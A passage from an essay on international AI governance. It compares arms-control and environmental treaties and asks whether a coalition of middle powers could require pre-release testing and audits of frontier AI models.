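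Independent evidence later helped to enforce the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that someone was again releasing large amounts of CFC-11, a banned chemical. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air measurements can't detect a secret AI training run in this way. More importantly, chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that stopped improving its models would have nothing comparable to sell.

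President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a secret weapons programme beside the sites it had declared. The IAEA then sought wider access, which many members have accepted. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986. An AI agreement modelled on it might keep frontier AI from spreading to other countries while the United States and China continued to race to develop it.

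President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers concluded that they added little to the nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors, and Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention. The convention has still made the weapons disreputable, and no government now openly claims to have them. But it is mostly a warning for AI, because a ban without inspections did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

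### Could a smaller group start alone?

By late October, more than 30 political leaders had backed the September call for control of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members let companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

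These countries would have more influence if they acted together. Suppose the tests cost a developer $2 billion a year, mostly in delayed sales, and it earns $1 billion a year in each of three markets. The developer would leave a market if only that market required the tests, but it would accept them if all three required the same ones, because leaving all three would lose it $3 billion a year.

The group could also share testing facilities and incident reports without American or Chinese agreement. If the UK joined, the group could combine the EU's legal powers with British testing expertise. The British government has said it will consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

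The likely members depend heavily on the United States. In November, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had all signed the September call, joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as did India, Japan and South Korea, according to VOA. VOA's account does not suggest that the declaration stops them from regulating AI, but they would be imposing conditions on American companies while relying on American chips and models. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that middle-sized powers pool the cost of developing their own AI, though it accepts that catching up is probably too expensive for any one of them.

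The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines began without the United States, China or Russia, and most countries joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia, which never joined. Countries that gave up a useful military technology could come under the same pressure.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing beats restraint by exactly 1, so a penalty of more than 1 would make restraint the better choice. For a company, losing access to several large markets could be a penalty of that size. It would matter much less to a government that expected AI to give it military dominance. So a coalition without the United States and China could probably change how companies report incidents and test the models they sell, but it could hardly stop either government from racing.
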